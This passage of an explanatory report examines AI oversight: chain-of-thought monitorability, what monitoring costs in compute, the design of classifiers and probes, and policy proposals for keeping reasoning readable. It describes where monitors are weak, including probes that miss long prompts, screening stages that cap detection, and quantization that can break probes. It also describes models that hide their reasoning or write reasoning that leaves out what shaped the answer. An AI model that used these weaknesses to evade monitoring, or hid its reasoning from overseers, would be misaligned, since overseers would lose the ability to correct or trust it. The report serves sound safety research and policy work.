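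Pachocki doesn't dispute that chain-of-thought monitoring is worth protecting, as the critics argue. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability, and he calls strengthening this monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research. He said he was replying partly to stop other companies from abandoning readable reasoning in the mistaken belief that OpenAI already had. Yet in *An Alien Mind*, an essay for OpenAI's research blog, he wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was steadily diminishing.

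His colleague Joshua Achiam rejects the goal itself. Achiam thinks protecting readable reasoning was worthwhile, but that the method was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop, and that safety strategies which depend on it will eventually fail. He therefore thinks efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond their written reasoning. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and nothing can replace it. Achiam answered that the problem was deeper than eventual failure, because coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique is unsound from the start. Shavit disagreed, pointing to research on measuring how far the technique can be trusted.

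The system card gives each of them some support. If OpenAI is right that capability caused most of the decline, Achiam's case gets stronger, because a ban on looping would not stop the decline. But no other method does what chain-of-thought monitoring does. Korbak wrote, in a post quoted by The Stack, that it is a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its reasoning. Greenblatt replied that this might come true only because the reasoning had lost nearly all its value. Ferreira and colleagues' probes had trouble with new questions, which is a reason to side with Greenblatt on the timing.

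## What oversight costs, and what developers have been asked to preserve

Running GPT-6 Astra at higher effort would give a monitor more reasoning to read, but each answer would take more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this kind of extra computation a monitorability tax. In its comparison, a smaller model that reasons for long enough can match the results of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total.

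A rough formula shows when this happens. Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight in the network, so

computation ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 25 billion weights needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. The large model uses 200 trillion operations and the small one uses 300 trillion, which is 50% more. If the small model needed only 4,000 tokens, both would use the same number of operations.

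*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term more broadly, to include all the costs to a developer of keeping a model monitorable. It compares these costs with the benefits to society.

Keeping reasoning in readable text can slow a model down without making it less accurate. CODI's hidden reasoning took less than half as long per arithmetic problem as written reasoning, but it also solved fewer of the problems, so a developer who cared most about accuracy would have kept the text anyway. Developers will have more reason to drop the text as hidden reasoning approaches the accuracy of written reasoning.

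OpenAI's recent research on how training affects monitorability suggests that models will keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down. It found that this ability improves when the base model predicts text more accurately, and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, developers would have to give up more capability with each generation to keep today's level of monitorability.

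### Making classifiers cheaper

Developers have published better figures for tools that screen conversations for misuse. Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognise forbidden content using synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Exstill* (2026), the 2025 version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computation of running the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computation and refusals limited how practical the system was to deploy.

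The 2025 system used one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which took about 50% more computation.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If it costs c₁ per conversation, the large classifier costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share f, then

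average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic to it. If the large classifier's cost is c₂ = 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline reduced the cost further, for a total reduction by a factor of 5.4.

The small classifier used most of the remaining compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which needs almost no extra compute. They also added a probe to the large classifier. The table shows the effect on compute overhead. Only the 23.7% figure was published. The others are that figure scaled by the reported compute ratios, and are approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models.

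| System | Cost, with 2025 system = 1 | Approximate overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer (2025) | 1 | 23.7% |
| One classifier for both | 1.5 | 36% |
| Small classifier, then large | 0.28 | 7% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | under 0.04 | under 1% |

The last figure matches *Exstill*, which reports an overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it also inconvenienced fewer users.

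The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. Attackers recruited by Anthropic found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 version, 2 in 226,000 on the single classifier, and 5 in 569,000 on the pair of small and large classifiers. These counts are too small to establish that the newer systems are stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that the version with probes did best, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

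### Why probes cost so little

A language model that monitors another model has to process the whole conversation with its own network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. If each token has 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while a monitor with 10 billion weights needs about 10 billion.

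Kramár and colleagues built more elaborate probes than this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. The system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends all other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If prompts are similar in length, this means sending only about 2% of them to Flash. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

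Keeping a probe accurate takes work. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a common design averages its score over all the tokens. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005, so the harmful passage barely affects the result. One of the new designs uses the highest score instead. Training directly on long prompts would also help, but it would raise the cost of training more than tenfold. None of this did much to stop attackers who adapt to the probe.

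Putting a low-compute screen first has another drawback. *Exstill* points out that the stronger classifier checks only what the screen flags. If a probe used as the screen misses 20% of attacks, the combined system will miss at least 20%, however good the second classifier is.

The monitors that use the least compute are also among the most exposed to changes in the model, since quantization can disturb a probe but not a classifier that reads text. If a speed-up broke Anthropic's probes and the company had to return to its small and large classifiers, the overhead would rise from about 1% to about 7%, which could cancel part of the savings from the speed-up.

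These figures are for detecting harmful requests, for which developers can generate plenty of labelled examples. Monitoring the model itself for misbehaviour seems to take more compute. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public service for misalignment and, according to *Exstill*, acknowledges that this takes significant compute. Constantin writes that OpenAI puts the compute used to watch its own systems at 20%, but does not explain which systems this covers or what the 20% is a share of, so a direct comparison with Anthropic's 1% would be unreliable.

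OpenAI also has a separate model, Safety Reasoner, that checks content against written policies. OpenAI saves computation by using smaller classifiers to select what the model assesses, and sometimes runs it in parallel with the service so that users don't have to wait. A check that finishes after the answer has been sent can still lead to an account suspension, but it can't block that answer.

### What researchers have asked for

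Suppose a developer has a language model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and has built a faster version that does most of this reasoning in hidden states. The proposals for protecting oversight differ considerably in what they would have this developer do before release.

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that the developer test how monitorable the new version is and publish the results, the method and its limitations in the system card. The developer would then weigh the scores alongside the model's other capability and safety results when deciding whether to release it. If the new architecture had no monitorable reasoning, the developer might explain in the system card why it went ahead. The paper also suggests that when monitorability falls during training, a developer might prefer an earlier version of the model, though that version will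 usually be less capable.

The paper sets no minimum score and acknowledges that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough. A developer could therefore measure a steep fall in monitorability, publish the result and release the model anyway. This flexibility is partly deliberate. The paper warns that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety measures, such as training methods that greatly improve a model's behaviour but make its reasoning slightly harder to monitor.

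OpenAI published detailed monitorability results for Astra, as the paper recommends. But the paper's suggestion that developers document their choice of architecture applies to models without monitorable reasoning, and Astra still writes some of its reasoning in text. A developer could add a little more hidden computation with each release without reaching a clear point at which it had to justify the decision.

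Testing can take little work or computing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any capable language model score reasoning for legibility and coverage, the two properties Anwar and colleagues also used. Such scores would detect reasoning that had become garbled or incomplete, but they could miss a coherent argument that leaves out what actually influenced the answer, as Astra's did on health questions. Tests with planted influences can expose such omissions, but they take more work to design and more runs of the model.

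### The interviews behind *Loss of Oversight*

In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published a broader assessment drawing on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. The researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

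The experts disagreed on whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, notes that the change would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. The experiments on small models give some support to both sides, since hidden states were faster than written reasoning but usually less accurate. A looped model can also use both, so developers don't have to choose.

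They also disagreed on whether a developer can prevent harm by watching only a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. This affects how much latent reasoning matters. If watching actions is enough, losing the reasoning text removes a useful extra source of evidence. If it isn't, the developer needs better evidence before release that the model is safe, and the reasoning text is one of the main sources of that evidence.

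In a post introducing the assessment, Taylor describes current oversight as decent, "not great, not terrible". Taylor writes that the institute's researchers want developers to be clear about which properties their safety claims rely on, measure those properties and forecast whether they will last. Otherwise a safety argument could stop being true without anyone noticing. The researchers also want developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, avoid training on the most informative and fragile sources of evidence, and keep logs that would let someone reproduce and investigate a worrying incident.

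For the faster model in the example, the developer would check which of its safety claims relied on reading the 2,000 tokens. This would apply to OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases. The recommendation also covers more kinds of speed-up than the position paper does, because it isn't limited to written reasoning. A developer who quantized a model would have to retest any probe that a safety claim depended on, even if the reasoning text had not changed.

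### Coordination between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. The advice applies "all else equal", which makes it much weaker for the model in the example, because a developer builds a faster model to be cheaper or more capable than the old one. The advice is most useful for choosing between two designs with similar performance.

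The forum also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning, because public attention would pressure developers to clean it up. The position paper describes the same danger but makes no recommendation either way. If the reasoning stays private, monitorability scores would usually come from the developer or from testers with special access, and the public could not check them.

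Delaney and colleagues explain why voluntary advice may not be enough. Suppose two rival companies could each cut their running costs by 20% by giving up readable reasoning. A company that switched alone could undercut its rival, but if both switched, neither would gain an advantage and both would lose a way to monitor their models. Each might therefore prefer an agreement to keep readable reasoning, but be unwilling to keep it if the other company did not.

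They consider voluntary agreements between companies, national policy and international agreements, and argue that the size of the monitorability tax determines which of these a government would need. A small tax might require little more than a shared norm. A large one would give each company a stronger reason to break its promise, so an agreement would need outside verification. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish monitorability tests and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring new architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. In the short term, the developer in the example would only have to test and publish, but a binding agreement could prohibit the faster model.

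In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that progress in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. They open with the incidents of summer 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Taken literally, their principle is stricter than any of the other proposals, because a developer could not release a faster model unless it was as open to scrutiny as the old one, however much it saved. The principle leaves open how to compare different kinds of scrutiny. For example, a model with less readable reasoning but better probes might be easier to check for known problems and harder to check for new ones.

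### What developers have to report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a reporting duty. According to Constantin, developers who sign the code must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers the developer's evaluations, its safeguards and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can judge the work. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

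Constantin observes that when a model stops reasoning in text, only its inputs and outputs remain. Five samples from the slower model in the example could include a lot of reasoning, if the developer counts that as output, while five from the faster model might contain little more than questions and answers. The developer could supply the required number of samples for either model, but the AI Office would have much less to examine from the faster one.

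LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. The choice of evidence matters more for a model that reasons in hidden states, because a transcript of its conversations would omit most of the reasoning. Investigators could regenerate hidden states like CODI's only if the developer had kept the exact weights and every input, which a law requiring only transcripts would not ensure.

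The UK is relying on cooperation for now. The AI Security Institute wants to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Documented decisions and commercial pressure

There is good evidence that the cost of oversight affects what developers do. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that computation and false refusals limited the usefulness of Anthropic's first classifiers, and the company redesigned them in response. OpenAI has accepted a significant cost to monitor Astra's use of tools. Its researchers have also stated that the company limited looping, an efficiency technique, to keep the model's reasoning legible for oversight. They did not give a figure for the resulting loss of speed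 or capability.

Delaney and colleagues infer from companies' incentives that competition "may" push developers to abandon readable reasoning. The inference is reasonable, since hidden reasoning could offer similar performance at lower cost. But incentives alone don't establish that a particular company has abandoned readable reasoning, or that it would do so after measuring how much monitoring ability it would lose.

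Commercial pressure alone can explain why a developer releases a few-step image generator, since step distillation saves computation. The resulting loss of likelihoods and intermediate images doesn't show whether the developer considered oversight and judged the saving more important, or never considered it. Similarly, SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell are documented as having fixed, unpublished guidance scales, but the developers' reasons are unknown.

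Most of the proposals would not settle this, because they concern written reasoning, which ordinary image generators do not produce. Taylor and colleagues' recommendation to track the properties that oversight depends on would be easier to apply to them. Before releasing a few-step generator, a developer could report whether it still provides usable likelihoods, whether negative prompts still work, and how often it produces unsafe images compared with its teacher. Some repairs, such as F2D2, also take little computation compared with the original training. Publishing the guidance scale would take none, and would help outsiders reset the thresholds of memorisation detectors that measure how strongly a prompt influences the image.
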